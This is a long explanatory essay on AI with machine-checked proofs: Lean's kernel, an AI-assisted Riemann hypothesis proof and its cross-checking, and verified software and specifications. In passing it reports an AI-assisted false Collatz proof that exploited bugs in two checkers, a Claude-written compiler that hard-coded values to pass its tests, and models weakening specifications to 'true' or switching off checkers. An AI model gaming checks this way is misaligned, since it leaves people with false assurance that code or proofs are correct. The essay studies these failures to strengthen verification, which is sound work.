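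The expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. The average time was 30 per cent lower with the system, although the final review took twice as long. The evidence comes from one person in one field, and the researchers didn't test what each component contributed. Still, the design makes clear which claims have passed an exact check and which have only a similarity score.

### The dispute over symbolic AI

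Researchers including Gary Marcus, Vaishak Belle and Artur d'Avila Garcez, a co-developer of logic tensor networks, argue that reliable AI needs explicit symbols and rules. Like Saba, they doubt that learning from examples is enough. Explicit rules also have the advantage that people can read and reason about them.

The usual objection to rules is that they take a lot of work to write and fail on cases the programmer didn't foresee. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods using more computing power eventually overtook systems built on human knowledge. But his general methods include search as well as learning, and a chess program that searches through legal moves follows explicit rules.

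Pan and colleagues' results show that a larger network can outperform a solver. On PrOntoQA, Logic-LM scored slightly higher than step-by-step reasoning when both used GPT-3.5 (85.0 against 83.0 per cent). With GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning rose to 98.8 per cent, while Logic-LM stayed about the same. Rules also take time to get right, since correcting those for even a single airline's refund policy took several hours.

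These arguments are mostly about accuracy, and a system can be very accurate without any guarantee. Proving that an output is right requires an exact specification and an exact way to check the output against it, and both are symbolic. A guarantee therefore needs symbols somewhere in the system, but the network that proposes the answers can be of any kind. This is a weaker claim than the one Marcus and his allies make.

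People also disagree about what counts as neurosymbolic. Marcus has counted chatbots that run code as evidence for his side. Kambhampati and colleagues are stricter, and call the label "undeserved" for systems in which a model only translates a problem and passes it to a solver. Most leading chatbots are already neurosymbolic under the broad definition, so their progress supports Marcus, but it could count against him under the narrow one.

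For someone who relies on the output, it matters whether an answer can bypass the symbolic program. A chatbot that decides when to run code can give an answer that no program has computed or checked. In LLM-Modulo, every plan has to pass its checker before anyone receives it.

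## Proofs checked by machine

Mathematical proofs suit this division between guessing and checking. Mathematicians may need years to find a proof, but a computer can check one by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. The largest test of the method so far came in November 2026, when a mathematician used a language model to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it in Lean.

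### How an unreliable source can produce a reliable proof

Suppose a language model makes many attempts to prove a statement. Each attempt has a probability p of being a correct proof, and a probability q of being a wrong one that the checker accepts anyway. Among the accepted proofs, the share that are wrong is

q / (p + q)

If the checker is sound, q is 0 and so is this share, whether the model succeeds once in ten attempts or once in a million, because the success rate affects only how many attempts are needed.

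If the checker has even a slight chance q of accepting a wrong proof, the quality of the model matters again. When the model's chance p of producing a correct proof is one in 1,000 and q is one in a million, about one accepted proof in 1,000 is wrong. If the statement is false, p is 0, and every proof the checker accepts is wrong, however small q is. A model that makes millions of attempts can therefore get a wrong proof accepted through a flaw in the checker that no mathematician would hit by accident.

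### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. A TypeScript compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs, and Lean rejects a value that isn't a proof of the stated theorem in much the same way. Such a value is a *proof term*, and the small part of Lean that checks it is the *kernel*. Here is a very short theorem:

```lean
theorem bracket_sum : 3 * (5 + 2) = 21 := rfl
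```

The statement comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `:=`. The term `rfl` proves that anything equals itself. The kernel computes both sides, gets 21 for both and accepts the proof. If a model wrote 24 instead of 21, the kernel would reject the proof.

A theorem can also cover infinitely many cases. Lean defines addition by two rules, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. The first rule immediately gives n + 0 = n, but 0 + n = n needs a proof:

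```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", `Nat` is the type of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Nat.succ` adds 1. `congrArg` applies the same operation to both sides of an equation. Lean translates these lines into one proof term, and the kernel then checks the following:

1. The statement makes sense, because both sides of the equation are natural numbers.
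2. When n is 0, the theorem requires 0 + 0 = 0. By the first rule, the left side computes to 0, so `rfl` is a valid proof.
3. For n + 1, the proof may use the previous case, 0 + n = n. Adding 1 to both sides gives (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1. By the second rule, the left side is the same as 0 + (n + 1), so this is the required equation.
4. Every natural number is either 0 or one more than another, so the rule of induction extends the result to all of them.

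People usually construct long proof terms with *tactics*, which are commands that run a program to write the term for them. A faulty tactic can waste time but can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the finished term. The same applies to a language model that writes the proof.

### Axioms and missing steps

Every proof starts from assumptions. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, rests on three axioms, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. Most mathematicians use such principles without comment.

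However, anyone can declare a further axiom:

```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The kernel accepts this because the theorem does follow from the axiom. A user can expose the trick by entering `#print axioms solved`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

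### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is defined for complex numbers s. When the real part of s is greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as possible. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

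On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with an internal version of Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the approach. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced this technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". In an ordinary paper, this would be a good reason to doubt the result, but Lean's kernel doesn't use the author's explanation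 when it checks a proof.

According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which Lean users call modules. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take about 200 days.

### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement that expressed "full confidence" in the proof, as Mint (2026) reports. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed it. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists the four things the communities had confirmed:

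- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem it proves is the expected one.
- The proof is valid.

Dozens of people built the library independently and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*.

To establish which theorem Alpöge had proved, the communities compared his with a definition already in Mathlib:

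```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if s is a complex number at which the zeta function is zero, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to suit Alpöge's argument.

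Two independent tools then confirmed the match. A tool like Comparator starts from a *challenge file* containing the agreed statement without a proof. It checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement and underlying definitions, and that its proof uses only permitted axioms. Members of the Lean community had recommended such files because they give everyone "a clear target".

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public log of his own checks. He found that the proof used only Mathlib's three standard axioms. The table combines his results, as reported by HeadTopics, with the joint statement's account of the checkers.

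| Checker | How it differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | The reference version, in C++ | Accepted every module during compilation |
| nanoda | Written separately, in Rust | Accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Has a formal proof of its soundness | Accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | Has a formal proof of its soundness | Accepted the proof |
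| lean4lean | Written in Lean | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

The communities checked an exported file that contained the proof as inert data. This matters because Lean source code can include programs that run during compilation, and a malicious program might tamper with the check.

On 22 November, some of Sutherland's additional checks were still running. iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* reports that one of them was a replay of the whole exported file through Lean's own kernel. The completed checks had found no errors. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and also found none.

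The library also proves a more general version of the hypothesis for *Dirichlet L-functions*, a family of functions related to zeta. It doesn't cover the wider families to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted an incorrect proof concerning the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

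On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" with no missing steps. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. The two checkers had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both, according to a postmortem by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The kernel's bug concerned *inductive types*, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build one. For example, we can build every natural number by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1. If one such definition contains another, the kernel makes a simplified copy for its checks. When the inner definition had a parameter that it never used, the copy omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Lean's other components normally catch a faulty expression there, but a program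 can bypass them by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

nanoda did examine that position. However, when a proof extracted one field from a record, the old version of nanoda failed to verify the name of the record's type. The false proof therefore hid an expression in the place that Lean's kernel skipped, and chose one that nanoda would wrongly accept.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows, and reported it. Lean's developers posted a repair within an hour. Jeremy Chen had independently found nanoda's bug about a week earlier, so it already had a fix. The release note in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) advised anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update both checkers. It also warned that the bug worked even with Comparator. Comparator can establish that a theorem has the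 right statement, but the fault was in the proof.

Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that both bugs were found when they were because models had become good enough to find them. Two other cases give this some support. Six days before the Collatz repair, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean FRO, that bug was less serious because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. In March 2026, AI had also helped to find bugs in the kernel of Rocq.

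Proof assistants had soundness bugs long before language models could find them. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle, another proof assistant, has had them too. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes the lean4lean checker, explains that ordinary tests tend to miss these bugs because the bugs usually occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong. A model that can try thousands of unusual definitions may be well suited to searching such places.

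### How much a second checker adds

Agreement between two checkers makes an accidental mistake less likely, although Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can share faults. Agreement is weak evidence that a proof is correct if someone designed it to pass both checkers. The bugs in Lean and nanoda were unrelated, but a person could still construct one input that triggered both.

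A second checker makes deception harder. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the Collatz proof needed two different bugs and an outdated version of nanoda. With five checkers, a forger would need a flaw in each and a single proof that exploits them all. But the checkers must be independent in the part that contains the flaw. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had adapted its treatment of inductive types from that kernel, so its acceptance of Alpöge's proof adds less evidence than nanoda's.

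Comparing checkers also helps developers find bugs before anyone exploits them. Lean FRO (2026) notes that disagreements between two checkers can expose errors "that neither would catch alone". It runs a public website, Lean Kernel Arena, which tests independently written checkers on the same examples. The organisers particularly want examples that a checker should reject, because correct proofs can't reveal unsoundness. Even a program that accepts everything would pass a test made only of correct proofs.

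A proof that a checker is sound protects better than agreement between several checkers, because it covers every input, including one designed to deceive. For this reason, con-leche and con-ron are probably the most important checkers in the Riemann case. Carneiro (2026) has also proved parts of lean4lean's kernel correct, and found and fixed a soundness bug in the process.

The proofs about these checkers assume that a compiler translates the checker correctly, that a processor runs it correctly, and that the underlying logic is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so these proofs must either assume consistency or rely on a stronger system.

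### What we still have to trust

Together, the things that must be right for a proof to mean anything are its *trusted base*. For Alpöge's theorem, this consists of:

- Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis and the definitions on which it depends
- Lean's logic and the three axioms
- at least one sound checker, and the software that reads the exported file into it
- the compiler, operating system and processor that run the checker

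The list does not include Claude, Alpöge or any of the tactics used to write the library. That is the method's main advantage, because reviewers of the 17-million-line proof can concentrate on a short statement and a few programs that are small by comparison. Hardware is also less of a worry than it was with the Pentium, because dozens of people compiled the proof on their own computers, and a faulty chip in one would not have affected the others.

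Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the objection that it seems circular for one computer to check another's work. It would be circular if a second language model judged the proof, since both might accept the same wrong argument. But a kernel applies fixed rules, however plausible an argument sounds.

People disagree about how long these safeguards will hold against better models. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager that within a year, an incorrect "proof" will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. Kumar's false proof did not survive, since any reviewer could see that it cheated, and even Claude found the problem. He had published it partly to promote his company, which uses Candle, a proof checker with its own proof of correctness. It also concerned a famous conjecture, so many people looked at it. A false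 proof of an obscure lemma would attract much less attention, especially if it were one file among thousands.

### When the formal statement is wrong

No kernel can check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive" when formalising it, a model could refute the formal statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would correctly accept the refutation, even though Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

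Members of the Lean community (2026) found a similar mistake that January in a formal statement about smooth solutions to an equation. Its author had meant the solutions to have a particular domain but had set it only as a default value, so anyone could replace it with an empty domain. Any condition on all the points of an empty domain holds automatically, because there is no point at which it could fail.

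The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case. Its formal statement fits on a few lines, and experts had years to examine it before anyone had a proof. The statement depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which takes much longer to read. But Loeffler and Stoll's project had already used that definition to prove established results, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a seriously wrong definition would probably have caused trouble in those proofs. Sutherland also tested whether the new proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. Most theorems and software specifications have had far less scrutiny.

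### A proof that nobody fully understands

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said he was "super excited" by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He noted that no human yet fully understands it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by December no journal had published a complete account that people could read. Early reviewers said that a central idea was to take methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of related problems that mathematicians had already solved, and apply them to the whole numbers.

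People often begin a large formal proof with a *blueprint*, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of the statements and how they depend on each other. Volunteers used one to formalise the prime number theorem, a much older result about how primes become rarer as numbers grow. With Alpöge's proof, mathematicians instead have to extract an explanation from finished code. Rubinstein has released a draft that explains some of the methods, and Alpöge says he intends to write up the argument properly.

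Some think mathematics without such an explanation misses its main purpose. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be an achievement in engineering but not in mountaineering. This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians value, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

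People can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. Mathematicians had already shown that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every odd composite number n fails the Miller–Rabin test for some a below 2(ln n)². A computer can then prove that n is prime by trying every a up to that limit, with no random choices. For a 300-digit number, the limit is about 950,000, so 20 random rounds are still much faster. But the deterministic version is now guaranteed to be correct, whereas until November its guarantee depended on an unproved conjecture.

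The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, the institute will consider the award once the formal verification is complete.

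## Programs proved correct, and the specification they are proved against

A proof checker can also check a theorem about a program. A user can ask a model for a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, instead of testing the code. The checker accepts or rejects the pair before the program runs, and an accepted proof covers every permitted input, as the proof about the adder does. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", as opposed to "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary words and get code that may contain bugs.

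A model that writes ten faulty proofs for every valid one wastes computing time but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Mathematicians agree on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis even though no one has proved it, but most programs have no formal statement of what they should do.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* P is a condition that the input must meet, and the *postcondition* Q is a condition that relates the output to the input. For a program f, the theorem to prove is

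for every x, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x))

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give the example of a program that removes the item at position k from a list, counting positions from 0. The precondition is that k is less than the length of the list. The postcondition has three clauses:

- The output is one item shorter than the input.
- The items before position k are unchanged.
- Every later item has moved one place to the left.

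For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Without the first clause, [1, 2, 4] would also pass. Without the second, [2, 2, 4, 5] would pass, and without the third, [1, 2, 4, 4] would pass.

A specification can easily omit a requirement. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts numbers requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The table shows what happens as the specification gets stricter.

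| Specification | Input | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 3, 1, 2 | the empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | 3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, same values | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | any | none |

Only one output satisfies the last specification for any given input, but a program could find it by trying every order. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so a program that checks a billion a second might run for 77 years. If speed matters, the specification has to limit the running time.

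### Loop invariants

Most programs contain loops, which repeat the same steps. This one adds up the n amounts on an invoice:

```python
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + amount[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't go through each pass separately. It relies instead on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Here, a suitable invariant is that `total` is the sum of the first i amounts and i is at most n. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, list three conditions that an invariant has to meet:

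1. It holds before the first pass. At that point `total` and i are both 0, and the sum of no amounts is 0.
2. Every pass preserves it. The loop adds the next amount and increases i by 1, so `total` is again the sum of the first i amounts. A pass begins only if i is less than n, so i can't go above n.
3. It implies the postcondition when the loop ends. The loop ends once i is no longer less than n. Since i is also at most n, it must equal n, and `total` is the sum of all the amounts.

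The invoice for Hill Ltd has amounts of 300 and 120, so `total` goes from 0 to 300 to 420. The statement "`total` is never negative" is also true throughout, but it is useless as an invariant here because it doesn't determine the final total. The three conditions show only that the result is right if the loop ends. It does end, because n − i falls by 1 on every pass and the loop stops when n − i reaches 0.

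No algorithm can find an adequate invariant for every loop, so someone has to guess, and language models can help. The verifier rejects wrong guesses, so they don't compromise the proof. Pirzada and colleagues' system first runs a conventional verifier on its own. It then tests simple comparisons between variables and constants, such as i ≤ n, and keeps those that the verifier can prove. If these aren't enough, the system prompts a language model for invariants and includes the verifier's results in the next prompt.

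The system solved 431 of 499 problems with the best of five open models. The symbolic search solved 75 problems without calling a model. The search helped the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the most, raising the number of problems it solved from 307 to 342. All the models ran on one local machine, so a company could use the method without sending its source code to anyone.

### What proofs used to cost

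Before language models could help, proving software correct took too much work for nearly all projects. In 2009, seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). That is about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

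Proving most programs correct would have cost more than their bugs did. Developers also had little reason to pay for proofs, because users bore much of the cost of bugs. Verification was therefore mostly limited to research projects and a few critical programs, such as the seL4 microkernel and the CompCert C compiler.

### How often models succeed

In 2025, models were much worse at writing proofs than code. Ye and colleagues' Verina benchmark has 189 small programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent, a correct specification for 52.3 per cent and a valid proof for 4.9 per cent. A model specialised in proofs wrote valid ones for 11.2 per cent. Up to 64 rounds of correction using Lean's error messages raised the best proof rate to 20.1 per cent.

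Success also depends on the language. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code and proofs. Together, the models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 per cent. Dafny and Verus pass the proof to an automatic solver, so a model only has to supply hints such as loop invariants, whereas in Lean it has to write the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the Lean code models have seen is mostly mathematics, with few proofs about programs.

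One of the tasks is the binary adder, which takes two numbers as lists of binary digits and returns their sum in the same form. It belongs to a group of 62 tasks on arithmetic with very long numbers. At least one model solved 48 per cent of that group in Dafny, but only 13 per cent in Lean and 5 per cent in Verus.

Models do better when the program already exists and they only have to add the hints. On a Dafny test of this kind, Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in just over a year. However, the 68 per cent is one model's score, while the 96 per cent includes every task solved by at least one of several models. The best single model reached 89 per cent.

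Their tasks usually need fewer than 100 lines of code. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 theorems from 23 real Lean projects, including compilers and network protocols. Proofs in such projects depend on definitions specific to each project, sometimes spread over many files. Gemini 3 Pro proved 41.0 per cent of the theorems when the prompt contained just the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 34.8 per cent when it contained as much of the project as would fit. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 31.2 and 23.2 per cent under the same two conditions. An open model specialised in mathematical proofs proved less than 6 per cent under either condition, so its skill in mathematics didn't carry over well to these projects.

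### The companies' claims

Several companies have since reported much higher scores. Harmonic announced that its prover had settled 183 of Verina's 189 statements (Shanker, 2025, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*). Logical Intelligence (2026) claims that its prover, Aleph, scores 100 per cent on Verina and 94 per cent on VeriSoftBench.

| Test | Best score the test's developers measured | Companies' own claims |
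|---|---|---|
| Verina, proofs only | 20.1% | Aristotle 96.8%, Aleph 100% |
| VeriSoftBench, all 500 theorems | Gemini 3 Pro 41.0% | none |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 theorems | Aristotle 69% | Aleph 94% |

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports the 94 per cent for 100 theorems, which are an easier test than the full set. VeriSoftBench's developers picked them because they were compatible with Aristotle, and had to supply extra lemmas. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65 per cent on these theorems, nearly twice its score on all 500 with full context. Aristotle's 69 per cent was measured independently, but Aleph's score on VeriSoftBench seems not to have been. For Verina, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* states that Verina's developers checked the perfect score.

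Even if all these scores are right, they only concern proofs against specifications that someone else has written. They are still a large advance on 4.9 per cent, and investors expect more. According to *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (The Indian Express, 2026), Axiom, a year-old company with about 20 employees, raised $200 million in March at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Harmonic was valued at $1.45 billion. Cade Metz of the New York Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and a newer start-up, &Truth, also want to verify software with Lean. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and &Truth hopes to do it in hours or days.

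### Faults outside the proof

Tests of CompCert, an older C compiler that is partly verified, show how well proofs can prevent errors in practice. Yang and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and reported more than 325 bugs. They found bugs in CompCert too, but only in its unverified parts. Optimisation is a common source of errors in other compilers, but in about six years of processor time they found no wrong results from CompCert's verified optimisation steps.

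Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and exchange messages. Through testing and code review, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or make it return wrong results. Most were at the boundary between the verified code and the unverified software around it, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about that software.

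### A verified compression library

The best-known verified program written by a language model had the same weakness. Early in 2026, Kim Morrison of Lean FRO had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Leonardo de Moura describes the project in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. Claude wrote the program, ran zlib's existing tests on it and then proved this theorem for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 gibibyte (about a billion bytes):

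decompress(compress(data)) = data

Claude had no special training in proofs and, according to de Moura, little human guidance. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the work still took about 660 sessions with Claude Code and 653 accepted changes over two months.

De Moura calls the size limit an artefact of how Claude built the proof. By June, Lean FRO had replaced the limit with a maximum output size that the user can set.

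The theorem rules out any loss of data, but it isn't a sufficient specification for a compression library on its own. The equation would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged, though a program that compresses nothing would presumably fail the existing tests. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, because `compress` didn't produce them.

Kiran Gopinathan tested the library in April. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude tested it by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification wouldn't lead Claude to give up early. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it had found two other faults.

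The first was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the program requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file could crash the program by recording a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

The second was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, computing the sum with 64 binary digits. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the last carry is lost and the result is 23. The program then tries to put up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into 23 bytes of memory, which can overwrite other data. This is the same overflow problem as in the four-column adder. It affected every version of Lean at the time.

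Neither fault contradicts the theorem, so the article's title is misleading. The runtime is also separate from the kernel that checks proofs. But a server crash affects users whether or not the fault was in the verified part, and the proof about the library assumes that the runtime works.

The original C version of zlib had memory errors in its own code. *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* (James, February 2026) summarises an audit that found a high-severity buffer overflow, an endless loop and a leak of memory contents. The two examinations used different methods, so their bug counts aren't comparable. Still, over 100 million runs without a memory error in the Lean code suggest that verification, together with a language that prevents many such errors, made the library much safer.

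### The case for routine proof

Kleppmann expects AI to make verification so much easier that it becomes a normal part of programming. He argues that models are well suited to writing proofs because a checker will reject any invalid proof. People would then not need to read AI-generated code, just as they don't need to read the machine code a compiler produces. He concedes that the difficulty will move to writing the specification, but considers this progress because specifying a program is much quicker than proving it correct by hand.

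De Moura adds that a model can exploit a test suite. Anthropic used Claude to write a 100,000-line C compiler, and he criticises it for hard-coding values that satisfy its tests but won't work in general. A proof covers all inputs, so a program that handles only the tested ones can't be proved correct.

He also suggests making specifications easier by using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For sorting, someone could write a few lines that repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining number. The model would then write a faster program and prove that both always give the same output. Companies already use Lean to verify some software of this kind. Amazon has done so for Cedar, which determines who may access what, and Microsoft is doing so for its cryptographic library, SymCrypt.

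### Software without an agreed specification

For much other software, nobody can write down what "correct" means. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection in The Indian Express. A social media service, for example, has to cope with the behaviour of millions of users, which its designers can't fully foresee.

Even existing code can be ambiguous. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, the security company Trail of Bits describes a test in which it had three leading models translate a C function to Python. The function adds 1 to a whole number, and all three models wrote `n + 1`. But if n is the largest number that fits, C doesn't define the result, while Python returns a larger number. The original programmer may have known that this case would never arise, or another part of the program may have relied on what one compiler did with it. The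 code alone doesn't show which, so it can't serve as a complete specification. Trail of Bits still wants formal verification for AI-generated code, but it considers clear specifications by experienced developers a requirement.

If models also write the specifications, people have to review them. Livshits's worry about reviewers who approve formulas without reading them applies here. Kleppmann thinks the risk of mistranslation is manageable but offers no evidence.

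Each side seems right about different software. Compression, encryption and compilers have fairly exact specifications, and so many other programs depend on them that proving them correct would be valuable even if no other software were verified. A social media company can't specify what makes a news feed good, but it could specify that private messages must reach only their recipients and prove that its software meets that requirement. De Moura accepts that specifications for medical devices or voting systems involve values as well as logic. A formal specification doesn't settle who should choose those values, but it lets outsiders see what the developers chose.

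### Checking a specification against what people meant

Ye and colleagues developed a method for testing specifications that a model has written. They call a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts every correct program. For a program that removes the item at position k from a list, the right precondition is that k is less than the length of the list. If the model writes "less than the length minus 1", the specification is unsound because it accepts a program that fails on the last item. If the model writes "less than the length plus 1", the specification is incomplete because it rejects correct programs that don't handle a position past the end of the list.

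To find such errors, the system compares the model's specification with one written by people. It first tries to prove that the two agree, and if that fails, it tests them on examples. Each task has a few correct examples and typically a dozen deliberately wrong ones, which a good specification must reject.

Ordinary users don't have a correct specification to compare theirs with, but they could still check it using examples. Someone who can't read Lean can see that 1, 2, 2 is the wrong way to sort 1, 1, 2. If a program showed them this as an output the specification allowed, they would know that a clause was missing. This only works if the program happens to find a revealing example.

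Trying to prove a program correct can also expose a bad specification. Harmonic's prover settled 183 Verina statements, proving 160 and refuting 23 with counterexamples. If the refutations are right, about one in eight of the benchmark's programs didn't meet its specification. At least two researchers had reviewed each task, and the programs had passed tests that ran every line of their code.

But a proof attempt is unlikely to reveal a specification that requires too little, because a weaker specification makes the proof easier. In the extreme case, a model can replace the postcondition with "true", which every program satisfies. Bursuc and colleagues had to block this trick, along with commands that switch off the proof checker.

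They then inspected a small random sample of the solutions that had passed, five for each language and source. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that were poorly translated from another language, although a language model had already checked the translations. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the checker had correctly accepted a proof, but the program didn't necessarily do what was intended.

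## Proving properties of the network itself

Claude has no proof like the one that comes with its compression library. But a language model is also a program, so someone could in principle prove a theorem about the model itself. If the theorem covered every prompt, nobody would have to check the outputs one by one.

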